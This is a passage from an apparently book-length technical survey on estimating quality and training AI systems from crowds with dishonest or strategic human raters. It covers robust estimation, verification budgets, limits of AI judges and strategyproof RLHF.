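The same reasoning applies to data other than ratings. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) consider n data points, of which a share α comes from the source of interest and the rest can be anything. They study two approaches for when α is below one half. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. The name comes from error-correcting codes, where a decoder may return several possible messages when there are too many errors to settle on one. In semi-verified learning, the algorithm also receives a few data points known to come from the source of interest, and it must return a single answer.

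Their standard example is estimating an average. Suppose each reviewer scores an AI system on 100 qualities, such as clarity and politeness, and the company wants the honest reviewers' average score on each. A reviewer's scores are then a point in a space of d = 100 dimensions. Let σ be the largest standard deviation of the honest points in any direction. Given at least about d/α points, the algorithm returns about 1/α candidates, and with high probability one of them lies within a distance of order

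σ × √(log(2/α) / α)

of the honest average. If α is at least 0.51, a single candidate is enough.

The algorithm works by giving the bad points as little as possible to pull on:

1. Give every data point its own estimate of the average. Choose the estimates so that each one fits its own point well, but all of them lie inside a small ellipse. A bad point can then distort the honest estimates only by changing the shape of the ellipse.
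2. For each point, find out whether an average of many points' estimates (at least αn/2 of them) would fit it nearly as well as its own estimate does. An honest point has plenty of similar points around it, so it usually passes.
3. Reduce the weight of the points that fail and repeat until the ellipse is small. In each round, honest points lose on average at most half as much weight as points in general, so together they always keep at least half of their original weight.
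4. Sort the estimates into clusters, rerun the procedure on each, and return one candidate per cluster.

A fake point close to the honest ones does little damage, and one far away ends up with little weight or in another cluster.

In *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) removed the logarithm and proved that an error of order σ/√α is the best possible when we know only a bound on the honest points' variance. They did not show how to reach that error quickly on such data. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) gave the first practical algorithm proven to come close.

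The square root comes from the limit on the honest points' variance. Colluders can surround an unrepresentative part of the honest points with similar fakes, so that the cluster the algorithm finds contains only a share α of the honest points. If the average of that share lies at a distance D from the true average, it contributes at least αD² to the honest points' variance. That variance is at most σ², so D is at most σ/√α, which is 2σ when a quarter of the points are honest and 10σ when one in a hundred is.

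Whether an error of 2σ is useful depends on the number of dimensions. If honest reviewers' scores vary by σ on each of the 100 qualities, one honest reviewer's scores are typically about 10σ from the average, so the candidate improves on asking one trusted person. With only four qualities, her scores would typically be 2σ away, and the untrusted crowd would add nothing.

The result is much weaker for training a model on people's choices. Charikar and colleagues applied their general bound to the logistic loss, which is used to train reward models, in the simple case where the prediction is a weighted sum of features. They found the bound essentially empty, because it does not guarantee a loss below log 2 (about 0.69), which a model can achieve by giving every comparison a 50% chance.

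### Choosing from the list

A manager needs only about log(m) trusted checks to choose from a list of m candidates, because each check can eliminate many candidates at once. Suppose every wrong candidate disagrees with the truth on at least half of all items, and each check reveals the truth about a randomly chosen item. A wrong candidate then survives one check with a probability of at most 1/2, and k checks with a probability of at most 1/2^k. With four candidates, nine checks bring the chance that any of the three wrong ones survives below 1%, and with 1,000 candidates, 17 checks are enough.

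The number of checks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but it also depends on how similar the candidates are. If the wrong candidates are wrong on only 10% of items, reaching the same confidence takes 55 checks for four candidates and 110 for 1,000. Steinhardt and colleagues require even more checks, 1,000, because they allow the checks to be noisy and need to detect even small differences in quality.

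The conversion also works in reverse. Suppose a method needs five verified points and the company has none, but a quarter of its data is honest. Five random points are all honest with probability 1/4⁵, or one in 1,024. The company can draw a few thousand groups of five from the untrusted data, run the method on each group as if it were verified, and collect the answers. At least one group is very likely to be entirely honest, so the list of answers very likely includes an accurate one. In general, a method that needs k verified points can be converted into one that needs none but returns a list of about (1/α)^k candidates, where α is the honest fraction of the data.

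In these results, "honest" only means that the data come from the same source as the trusted checks, so those checks determine whose judgement the method recovers. If a gang checked the list of candidates against its own reshuffled verdicts, it would pick its own candidate by the same mathematics.

### More accurate lists

A list with an error of 2σ may be of little use even to a manager who can pick the best candidate. The error can be smaller if the honest points follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread in every direction. The best error for a list of moderate length is then of order σ × √log(1/α). With one honest point in a hundred, that is about 2σ instead of 10σ, ignoring constants. But the error still doesn't go to zero, however much data the company collects.

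Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked whether a longer list could remove this floor. They proved that it can. For normally distributed honest data with σ = 1, a list of length

L = exp(C × log²(1/α) / ε²)

is enough for one candidate to lie within ε of the truth, where C is a constant. (Here ε is a distance, measured in standard deviations.) The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. They also proved that every method needs a list whose length grows in this way, so the exponential is unavoidable.

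Their proof bounds the number of different averages that the same dataset could support. A candidate average is plausible if a share α of the data could be a normal cloud centred on it. Each plausible candidate is assigned the region of space closer to it than to any other. When the candidates are far apart, each cloud keeps at least half of its points in its own region, so each region contains at least a share α/2 of all the data. The regions don't overlap, so there can be at most 2/α candidates. When candidates are close together, too many of a cloud's points can fall in other candidates' regions for this count to work. Chen and colleagues then use the geometry of the normal distribution to show that the clouds still keep enough points in their own regions, in total, to limit the length of the list.

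To choose from such a list, the manager needs about log(L)/ε² trusted points. Without any untrusted data she would need about d/ε², since averaging k trusted points gives an error of about √(d/k). The table compares the two for α = 0.25 and d = 1,000, with every unknown constant set to 1:

| Error ε | Length of list | Trusted points, using the list | Trusted points alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1,000 |
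| 0.5 | about 2,200 | 31 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | about 10^83 | 19,000 | 100,000 |

The algorithm greatly reduces the number of trusted points needed when there are many dimensions and the company can accept a moderate error. However, the number of untrusted points it needs grows exponentially with L. At an error of 0.5, that is already about e^2,200, far more than anyone could collect. Chen and colleagues correctly describe the running time as polynomial for fixed α and ε, but the part that depends on α and ε can be astronomically large.

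Human ratings also poorly fit the assumption of a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, because most rating scales have only a few steps and people disagree more about some qualities than others. The result shows that a dishonest majority does not make low accuracy inevitable, but a company could not apply the algorithm directly to its reviewers' scores.

### Many raters with a few judgements each

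Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, determined exactly how small the honest share can be when each rater judges a fixed number of items and the number of raters is unlimited. In their market research example, a company holds opinions from millions of customers, each covering a few products, and later wants to know what students think, but it never recorded who was a student. It can hire some students to evaluate a small random sample of products and use their answers as the trusted checks. The students in the old data then count as the honest raters, and everyone else may answer in any way.

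Suppose every item has a yes-or-no answer, each rater judges r random items, and honest raters err independently with probability p. Given enough raters and a number of trusted checks that doesn't depend on M, one can recover all but a share ε of the answers if

α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r.

If α is at or below this threshold, the other raters can make the data worthless.

The proof of the threshold starts with any r items, which have 2^r possible patterns of answers. An honest rater reports the correct pattern with probability (1 − p)^r, so among the raters who judged exactly these items, the correct pattern has a share of at least α(1 − p)^r. If α is above the threshold, this share is larger than 1/2^r, the average share of a pattern. The manager can then cross out every pattern whose share is 1/2^r or less. This always keeps the correct pattern and removes at least one other, since the patterns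 can't all have above-average shares.

If α equals the threshold, the honest raters alone give no pattern a share above 1/2^r. The dishonest raters can then add to the less common patterns until all patterns are equally common. The data then look like coin tosses for every set of items, whatever the truth is.

| Judgements per rater r | Threshold if p = 0 | Threshold if p = 0.1 | Threshold if p = 0.3 |
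|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.1% (1/1,024) | 0.28% (about 1/357) | 3.5% (about 1/29) |

The first row matches the limits of majority voting. More judgements from the same rater help because the rater's answers are either all honest or all suspect, which links the items they judged. A single answer can't link items in this way.

But a crossed-out pattern is a weak clue. It says only that one combination of answers is wrong. For r = 2, Meister and Valiant combine these clues as follows:

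1. Suppose the data rule out "change A is sound and change B is buggy". Then if A is sound, B must be sound too, and if B is buggy, so is A. For every pair of changes, at least one possible verdict on A settles the verdict on B.
2. Go through all the other changes in this way. One of A's two possible verdicts must settle at least half of them. Call this A's informative verdict and the opposite one its uninformative verdict.
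3. Guess that every change has its uninformative verdict, and test the guess with trusted checks on a random sample.
4. If all the checks agree with the guess, it is probably right for nearly all changes, and the work is done.
5. If a check disagrees, the change it tested has its informative verdict, which settles at least half of the remaining changes. Repeat with whatever is left.

So a wrong guess is as useful as a right one. For larger r, the algorithm makes similar guesses to reduce clues about r items to clues about r − 1 items, and it uses further checks to find the wrong ones. A wrong guess settles a smaller share of the items in this case, so the number of checks rises steeply with r. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the fast version of the algorithm needs about 4^r/ε checks. With ε = 0.05, that is 320 checks for r = 2 but about 21 million for r = 10. Meister and Valiant also describe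 a slower method that needs only about 700 checks for r = 10, but its running time grows at least as fast as M^r.

The number of raters required is a worse obstacle. Every set of r items needs several raters who judged exactly that set, so N has to grow roughly as M^r. For 100 products and two opinions per customer, this means tens of thousands of customers, which a large retailer could manage. For 10,000 code changes, it means 100 million reviewers if each judges two changes, and 10^40 if each judges ten, which is the case where the threshold of one honest rater in 1,024 applies.

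Steinhardt and colleagues' method, by contrast, can work with as many raters as items but needs many more ratings from each. For α near 1/1,024, the factor 1/α³ alone is about a billion ratings per rater. Even a better analysis probably couldn't get their approach to Meister and Valiant's threshold. When each row has only r entries, some table of rank r fits all of them exactly, so a method that looks for low rank can distinguish at best about r groups and would miss an honest group smaller than 1/r of the crowd. Meister and Valiant left open whether any method could work with both few judgements per rater and a moderate number of raters.

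### What the honest minority must get right

These theorems assume almost nothing about the dishonest raters and a good deal about the honest ones. Besides independent errors, Steinhardt and colleagues require reliable raters to rank items roughly as the manager does, in an exact sense. For any two items, and for every reliable rater,

gap in true quality ≤ L × (gap in the rater's average ratings) + ε₀,

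where the manager's view defines the true quality and the gaps run from the better item to the worse one. The number L (here unrelated to the length of a list) measures how faintly the rater perceives a difference, and ε₀ is the largest difference that she may miss altogether. The method's selection then falls short of the best one by at most

(L + 1) × ε + ε₀.

Suppose reliable reviewers approve sound changes 60% of the time and buggy ones 40% of the time. A true gap of 1 then appears as a gap of 0.2, so L is 5. The error term is three times as large as it is for raters whose average ratings match the manager's (L = 1). More ratings can offset this, but ε must be a third as large, which requires 81 times as many ratings per rater.

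Collecting more ratings does not reduce ε₀. Suppose reliable reviewers can't see the simultaneous-save bug and approve changes with the bug as often as sound ones. The gap in their ratings is 0 while the true gap is 1, so ε₀ must be 1, and the guarantee is empty on a scale from 0 to 1. Formally, one such pair of changes is enough to force ε₀ to 1. In practice, a rare bug would probably spoil only the part of the selection that contains it.

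The method uses trusted checks only to choose among the patterns it has found in the crowd's ratings, so the checks do not fix this problem. Senior engineers might discover the bug in several of the changes they test. But if every large group of reviewers approves changes with that bug, every list the engineers can choose from includes such changes, and they can only pick the least bad list.

Charikar and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit. One candidate will be close to the honest reviewers' average, but if honest reviewers overrate long answers, so will that candidate. Their definition also requires the verified points to come from the same source as the honest data. Engineers who see more than honest reviewers are a different source, and the list may not contain a candidate that matches their judgement.

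In Meister and Valiant's setting, a blind spot shared by honest reviewers can make the algorithm rule out the correct answer. Suppose 70% of reviewers are honest, each judges two changes, and the honest ones are right about ordinary changes 90% of the time but about the simultaneous-save bug only 20% of the time. If one change is sound and the other has the bug, honest reviewers who judge both correctly make up 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 13%, of all reviewers. If the dishonest reviewers avoid that correct pair of judgments, its share stays below the 25% cut-off and the algorithm rules it out.

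## What a limited number of trusted checks can buy

Suppose the software company's senior engineers can run and test only 50 of the 10,000 code changes in full. The company can't get correct labels for the rest by checking them, but it can use the 50 results to decide which reviewers to believe, or to measure how far the reviewers' verdicts are off on average. How useful the checks are depends largely on whether a reviewer who is right about one change is likely to be right about the next.

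### Learning a rule from a hostile crowd

A developer usually wants a rule, such as a reward model, that works on new items as well as on those people have already rated. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, proved that she can learn one even if 80% of the raters are adversaries. The number of trusted checks she needs doesn't depend on the number of items or the accuracy she wants.

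PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that, with high probability, the learned rule is wrong on at most a share ε of new items from the same source. The rule must be a threshold function, which computes a score for each item and answers yes if the score is above zero. Some rule of the chosen type must fit the true answers perfectly. Adversaries may collude and answer however they like, while an honest rater's chance of error is at most p on each item.

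Take 200 reviewers, of whom 40 are honest and wrong at most 1% of the time. If all of them judge one change, the most wrong votes to expect are 160 from the colluders and 0.4 from the honest reviewers, or 80.2% of the total. In general the ceiling is

1 − (1 − p) × α.

A verdict with more support than this must be correct. The algorithm demands a bigger majority, 1 − (1 − p)α/4, to leave room for chance. Here that is about 95%, and the procedure runs as follows:

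1. Poll the crowd on a change.
2. If at least 95% agree, accept their verdict without a check.
3. If fewer agree, have an engineer test the change, dismiss everyone who was wrong about it, and start again with the remaining crowd.
4. Once honest reviewers make up 70% of the crowd, accept every majority verdict.

Colluders can't get the company to accept a wrong verdict, because they need about 190 of the 200 votes and nearly all 40 honest reviewers vote the other way. If they vote wrongly anyway, the change goes to an engineer and they lose their jobs. Their only safe course is to answer correctly, which gives the company the right label. Zeng and Shen call this a win-win argument.

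One check removes a group of colluders who all vote wrongly together, but colluders can slow the process by sacrificing only a few members at a time. In the worst case, a check removes about 2.5% of the workforce, including up to 1% of the honest reviewers, so the honest share rises from 20% to 20.3%. Repeating this calculation shows that the honest share reaches 70% after at most about 40 checks, within the company's budget of 50.

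The company also uses the checked changes to screen reviewers, keeping only those who got all of them right. The checked changes work like a gold set, except that the algorithm picks them, and it picks the ones on which reviewers are divided.

Labeling a whole training set reliably could still take many votes per item. The algorithm needs fewer votes in total because it learns three rules of moderate accuracy: one on ordinary items, one on a mix of items on which the first rule does little better than chance, and one on items where the first two disagree. A majority vote of the three is much more accurate than any one of them. For a final error of 1%, each rule needs an error of at most 5% on its own items. The total number of crowd labels is a constant multiple of what a learner with perfect labels would need, though the constant grows at least as fast as 1/α².

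The same pruning works when raters compare two items instead of labelling one. The algorithm sorts the items using these comparisons, then uses labels only to find where the answer changes from no to yes. With 10,000 sorted items, a binary search finds that point after about 14 labels. This helps when comparing is easier than labelling, as when junior doctors can say which of two patients is sicker but only a specialist can say who needs intensive care.

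### Honest raters who almost never err

The theorem requires p to be below α/16. With 20% honest raters that means an error rate below 1.25%, and with 50% it means one below about 3%. The code reviewers in the running example are wrong 10% of the time, so they fail the condition whatever their share of the crowd. (If most of them are honest, simpler methods work.)

The reason is that checks also remove honest raters who make mistakes. Suppose the 40 honest reviewers each have a 10% error rate. On a typical change, four of them vote wrongly. If six colluders join them, the majority falls to 95%, just under the cut-off for this error rate, so an engineer tests the change. The company dismisses the ten people who voted wrongly and keeps 36 honest reviewers out of 190, so the honest share falls from 20% to 19%. The colluders can keep repeating this.

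The condition is somewhat stricter than the proof needs, because checks raise the honest share as long as p is below (1 − p)α/8, which is about 2.4% for α = 0.2. An earlier theorem by Awasthi and colleagues, which Zeng and Shen generalise, required honest raters who never err. A company could also meet the condition by buying majority verdicts from teams. If five honest reviewers are each independently wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong on only 0.9% of changes. But fewer than one in 3,000 five-person teams drawn at random from this crowd would be entirely honest, as that figure requires.

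The "on every single item" requirement is harder to satisfy. Suppose 80% of honest reviewers miss the simultaneous-save bug and the colluders approve the change too. Then 96% of the crowd approves it, and the algorithm accepts the verdict without a check. Colluders who can see the bug could do more harm by rejecting the change. If all 160 reject it, only 84% of the crowd agrees, so an engineer tests the change and confirms the bug. The company then dismisses the 32 of its 40 honest reviewers who missed it.

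Zeng and Shen motivate their work with a survey in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those respondents presumably did not collude, and many of them would do well on other questions. The theorem applies to such a crowd only if the people who know the right answer are also almost always right about everything else.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

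A company that can't identify a trustworthy group of reviewers may still want to know how often an AI system's changes are sound. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues named in 2023, makes no assumption about individual raters. Engineers test k randomly chosen changes. Reviewers judge those changes and M others. Write s for a change's true score (1 if it is sound, 0 if not) and c for its cheap score (1 if the reviewers approve it). Then

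estimate = (average of c over the M unchecked changes) + (average of s − c over the k checked changes).

The first average is precise but biased, and the second measures and removes that bias. The result is right on average whatever mistakes the reviewers make, provided the engineers randomly choose which changes to check and judge them correctly. If engineers can see the simultaneous-save bug, it does not bias the estimate, even if every reviewer approves the changes that contain it. The method does not reveal which unchecked changes contain the bug, so it is much better suited to testing a system than to training one.

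The variance of the estimate is

Var(c) / M + Var(s − c) / k.

The first term hardly matters when there are thousands of cheap judgements. The second term depends on how often reviewers and engineers disagree, and more cheap judgements don't reduce it.

Suppose 90% of the AI system's changes are sound, and the reviewers approve 95% of the sound changes and 60% of the buggy ones. With 50 checks, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Ignoring the reviewers and averaging the engineers' 50 results would give a standard error of 4.2 points, so using the reviewers' 10,000 verdicts makes the estimate worse because the correction is so noisy.

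A weighted average of the two estimates avoids this. With the best weight and plenty of cheap judgements, k checks are worth

k / (1 − ρ²)

checks, where ρ is now the correlation between the true score and the cheap score. In the example ρ² is 0.14, so 50 checks do the work of 58. The standard error falls to 3.9 points.

### Why a weak judge saves at most half the checks

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how large this saving can get. They focused on AI judges, which developers use as cheap substitutes for experts, but they point out that the mathematics covers any cheap evaluator, including crowdworkers. They first proved that no other unbiased estimate from the same yes-or-no scores has a lower variance than the weighted average, if the checks fall on random items and nothing is known about which items the judge gets wrong.

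They then proved that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge is right at least half the time but no more accurate than the system it evaluates, so the factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2. Judgements from such a judge can at best halve the number of trusted checks the company needs, however many judgements it collects.

A system that is right 90% of the time shows where the limit comes from. A judge who is no more accurate than the system makes errors on at least 10% of items. Such a judge is most useful when it rejects all of the system's failures and an equal number of its successes. Every approved item is then correct, but the rejected items, which make up 20% of the total, are equally likely to be right or wrong. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, without the judge. The judge therefore reduces the variance by a factor of 1.8, and this factor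 approaches 2 as the system gets closer to perfect.

More accurate judges can reduce the number of trusted checks further. If a judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the system being evaluated, the limit on the reduction rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20. Dorner and colleagues expect such reductions where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The limit is therefore tightest for a new system that outperforms the available judges, when a developer most needs the help.

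In practice, savings were smaller than the limit allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, the savings factor exceeded 2 only when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot answers, the factor with GPT-4 as judge was below 2 for all six models compared. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers helped a little. Dorner and colleagues also analyzed MMLU's 57 subjects separately, because a judge who is weaker overall might be stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject.

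### Agreement is a poor guide to bias

Agreement with experts is a poor measure of a judge's usefulness, though developers often use it to justify a cheap judge. If a judge agrees with the truth on a share a of items, its errors may all point the same way, so it can overrate or underrate a system by as much as 1 − a. It may also overrate one system and underrate another, so without further assumptions, its ranking of two systems is only safe if their true scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − a). At 85% agreement, that is 30 percentage points. The best systems often differ by only two or three points, and ranking them safely would require agreement of about 99%.

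A judge can even agree with the truth often without knowing anything about which answers are right. If a system is right 95% of the time, a judge who approves a random 95% of its answers agrees with the truth on 90.5% of them. Her average verdict has no bias, but the company cannot know that without measuring the bias, so her verdicts don't reduce the number of checks it needs.

Low agreement can be harmless. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that had the right answer to only 60% of MMLU questions and chose a random wrong answer to the rest. It ranked the models almost perfectly because its mistakes did not favour any of them. A judge whose mistakes depend on the system can get the ranking backwards. Suppose a judge marks two-option questions against its own answers, and every system under test gets right all the questions that the judge gets right. A better system also gets right more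 of the questions that the judge gets wrong, and the judge marks those answers as mistakes, so the better system receives a lower mark.

The share of failures that the judge catches is a more useful figure. ρ² cannot exceed this share for any judge who does better than chance on average over good and bad outputs. If reviewers catch 10% of the buggy changes, their verdicts can reduce the number of checks by at most a tenth, even if they correctly approve nearly all the sound ones.

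### How both theorems can be true

Zeng and Shen need about 40 checks in the running example. By the usual formula, estimating an accuracy of around 90% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 checks, and using a judge no better than the system can reduce this only to 500. These results seem to conflict on how useful each check is.

The difference is how much a check on one item tells us about the others. In Zeng and Shen's setting, some raters are almost always right, so catching a colluder in a wrong verdict on one change discredits his verdicts on all the rest. After about 40 checks, the majority vote of the remaining raters is almost always right. It is then far more accurate than the AI system, and the factor-of-two limit no longer applies.

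Dorner and colleagues treat the cheap score as a black box. Under that assumption, a check reveals the error on one item and improves the estimate of the average error, but does not show which other items are scored wrongly. The assumption fits the simultaneous-save bug when all 200 reviewers miss it, since dismissing some of them would not improve the verdicts of the rest.

A company can partly test which case it is in. If the reviewers who fail one check also tend to fail the next, dismissing people will help. If failures cluster on certain kinds of change, the company should spread its checks over those kinds and correct each separately. The factor-of-two limit still holds within any kind where the reviewers are no more accurate than the system. The second pattern seems at least as likely for human feedback, because many raters share the known biases towards length, formatting and flattery.

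### Bias that comparisons cannot reveal

A developer who already suspects a particular bias might try to estimate it from the comparisons themselves, without any checks. She could add a term for length to the Bradley-Terry model, so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B) + b × (x(A) − x(B))),

where x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and b is the raters' bias towards length. Fitting the model would give her the bias and the true rewards together.

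Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the length bias b can't be estimated from comparisons alone when each answer has its own reward. Adding any number to the reward of every long answer and subtracting the same number from b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If bias adds 0.5 to a long answer's apparent reward, the comparisons fit just as well with unbiased raters and long answers that really are better by 0.5. In tests on 48 sets of verdicts from AI judges, the data contained no information about b, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The same algebra applies to human raters.

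Statistical software will return a value for b anyway, by assuming that quality and length are unrelated, an assumption usually hidden in the settings. Xu and colleagues simulated judges and found that the correction helped when the correlation between quality and length was low, but made the ranking worse once the correlation passed a point that varied between 0.22 and 0.60. On real summaries, where people gave longer ones higher scores, the method found 52% of the best summaries without the correction and 43% with it.

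A few trusted comparisons can show whether to use the correction. Xu and colleagues switch it on only if the corrected model agrees with the trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this test never switched on a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But it often left useful corrections off, switching them on only 34% of the time with ten trusted comparisons and 59% with 40.

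The other remedy is to change what the raters compare. If they see a short and a long version of the same content, the quality is equal, so their preference measures b directly. In the largest such experiment, the data gave a precise estimate of b. (A developer can similarly measure bias towards whichever answer comes first, and easily, by showing the same pair in both orders.) The method requires someone to write two versions that she knows are equally good. This is feasible for padding and formatting, but not for the simultaneous-save bug, because nobody can write a matching pair with and without a bug they don't know about.

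### Asking experts what they can rule out

Checks are more useful if experts don't have to know the full answer. Yin and colleagues estimate a system's accuracy using specialists who can only say that an option in their own field is wrong. To derive the formula, let a question have K options, let A be the system's accuracy, and let a specialist rule out one of the K − 1 wrong options, chosen at random.

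If the system is right, it never picks the ruled-out option. If it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the ruled-out one is 1/(K − 1). The system therefore picks a ruled-out option on a share (1 − A)/(K − 1) of questions. If q is the share on which it avoids the ruled-out option, then 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), so

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

The price is a larger variance. To match the precision of one full answer, the method needs

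1 + (K − 2) / A

A specialist's "no" rules out only the option in their field, so it takes several "no" answers to match the precision of one full answer when estimating a system's accuracy. With ten options and a system that is right 80% of the time, it takes 11. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 71, so the method suits systems that are already fairly accurate. Sometimes the option in a specialist's field is the right one, and their "yes" is then a full answer. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the two kinds of answer, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance.

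The estimate also served as a training signal in an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts. But the "no" answers in all these experiments came from the benchmarks' answer keys, not from real specialists, so none of those answers was wrong.

Specialists' mistakes would bias the estimate. Suppose there are four options, the system is right 70% of the time, and specialists fail to recognise one in ten of the cases in their own field. If these misses are unrelated to the system's errors, its estimated accuracy drops to 64%. If they all fall on cases the system gets wrong, the estimate rises to 71%, because the system gets credit for not choosing the right answer when a specialist has mistakenly ruled it out.

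### Reviewing every flag and a sample of the rest

Random checks are useful for measurement, but most of them land on items with nothing wrong. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that also directs checks to answers that are likely to be wrong. One AI system answers, and a cheap auditor flags answers that seem wrong. A more expensive judge, such as a human expert, reviews every flagged answer and a fixed share of the others, chosen at random after the auditor has decided.

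Suppose the company's reviewers are the auditor, its engineers are the judge, and the engineers can run several hundred checks. The reviewers flag 500 of the 10,000 changes, and the engineers test all 500 and find that 300 are buggy. The engineers also test 190 of the other 9,500 changes (2%) and find four buggy ones. Of the 690 changes tested, 44% are buggy, but that figure is useless as an estimate for the whole collection because flagged changes are heavily over-represented in the sample.

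Weighting each result by one over its chance of selection corrects the estimate. A flagged change counts once, and an unflagged one counts 50 times. The four bugs found among the unflagged changes therefore count as 200, which brings the estimate to 500 buggy changes, or 5%. The weights make the estimate unbiased but noisy. Its standard error is about one percentage point, and sampling 0.5% of the unflagged changes instead of 2% would double that.

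If the company only wanted to estimate the overall rate, testing 690 changes at random would be slightly better, with a standard error of 0.8 points. But random testing would uncover only about 35 bugs, compared with 304 for the flag-and-sample scheme, so the scheme is better for correcting mistakes and for producing training examples of what raters miss.

The random sample also covers cases that the pruning algorithm skips. Pruning only checks changes that divide the crowd, so a bug that almost everyone approves never reaches an engineer. Under flag-and-sample review, such a change still has a 2% chance of being tested, and a reviewer can't lower that chance by no longer flagging changes.

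However, a small chance of review may not discourage bad answers. If the auditor flags nothing and the judge is always right, a bad answer is penalized 2% of the time, so the penalty has to be more than 50 times what the AI system gains from an undetected bad answer. Agarwal and colleagues add that an auditor who flags good answers more often than bad ones can reverse the incentive. They have not tested the scheme with a fallible judge, since in their experiments the AI system wrote programs and automatic tests determined whether each one worked. With human judges, the weighted estimate measures quality as those judges see it, and any mistake the engineers share with the reviewers remains in the result.

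## Theory of raters with interests of their own

Unlike a rater who is simply mistaken, a rater who wants to steer the model changes her answers depending on the aggregation rule, because she picks the answer that brings the result closest to what she wants.

Suppose five reviewers compare four versions of a program, A, B, C and D, in every possible pair. All five prefer both A and B to the other two, and three of the five prefer B to A. B wins 13 comparisons and A wins 12. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model gives the highest reward to the version with the most wins, so B comes first. One of the two reviewers who prefer A can put A first by falsely reporting that C and D are better than B, which reduces B's wins to 11. If the choice between A and B depended only on the votes on that pair, this lie would not change the result.

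The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by their number of pairwise wins. RLHF implicitly uses this rule, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how this can give raters who understand the rule a reason to misreport their preferences.

Theorems that assume bad raters can answer however they like also cover this reviewer, but they require an honest majority or some trusted checks to neutralise her. Economists who study voting instead look for rules that give her no reason to lie. A rule is strategyproof if no single rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

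### One rater against a hundred

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked whether training methods for raters with conflicting preferences have this property. In their model, each of N raters compares r pairs of answers. A rater's true reward for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as length. She may answer as if her weights were different, and she cares only about how good the final policy is by her true weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters.

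They examined one method that maximises the average reward and one that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. A single rater can manipulate both. Suppose Dana cares only about a program's speed and Eli only about its readability. Program A scores 1/2 on both features, while program B scores 3/4 on speed and 0 on readability. With honest reports, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 3/4, so the averaging method chooses A, which is worth 1/2 to Dana. If she answers as though she disliked readability as much as she likes speed, A's total falls to 1/2 and the method chooses B, which is worth 3/4 to her.

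The damage can be far greater. Suppose 100 raters each give accuracy a weight of 0.01 and care about nothing else, and the largest weight anyone can report is 1. One more rater cares only about recommendations of his employer's product, with a weight of 1. Two answers are possible:

| | Accuracy | Recommendations | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

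When all raters report honestly, A's total is 0.9999 and B's is 0.01. Nobody cares about emoji, but if the last rater pretends to care only about them, B's total rises to 0.99995 and B wins. The true total falls by 99%, and making B's recommendations rarer would bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%. The example depends on the other raters' weak preferences, since this lie would fail if each of them gave accuracy a weight of 1.

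### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any strategyproof method can lose a share (N − 1)/N of the value that the best policy would achieve, where N is the number of reviewers. With 200 reviewers, that share is 99.5%, and collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce it.

The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections from the 1970s. If voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rule without an element of chance is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets her favourite. The argument then runs as follows:

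1. Set up a training problem that copies an election. There is one prompt with several possible answers, and each answer has a feature of its own, so raters can rank the answers in any order. Each rater values her favourite at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1, and the rest at almost 0.
2. A strategyproof training method turns the raters' reports into one answer, so it works as a strategyproof voting rule. Either it has a dictator, or at most two answers can ever win.
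3. Suppose it has a dictator. Let her favourite be the answer that everyone else likes least, and her second choice be everyone else's favourite. The method picks her favourite, with a total value of about 1, although her second choice has a total value of almost N. It loses a share (N − 1)/N.
4. Suppose only two answers can ever win. If all the raters put both near the bottom of their rankings, the method loses almost everything.

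Adding chance doesn't help, because by a later version of the theorem, a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictators and rules limited to two answers. If N raters each have a different favourite but share a second choice they value almost as much, a randomly drawn dictator picks an answer with a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would have a total value of almost N.

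These are worst cases. A dictator does little harm if the raters mostly agree, and the theorem does not apply if the developer can rule out some patterns of preference or some sets of possible policies.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues used such a restriction to design a method that is nearly strategyproof. It works in five steps:

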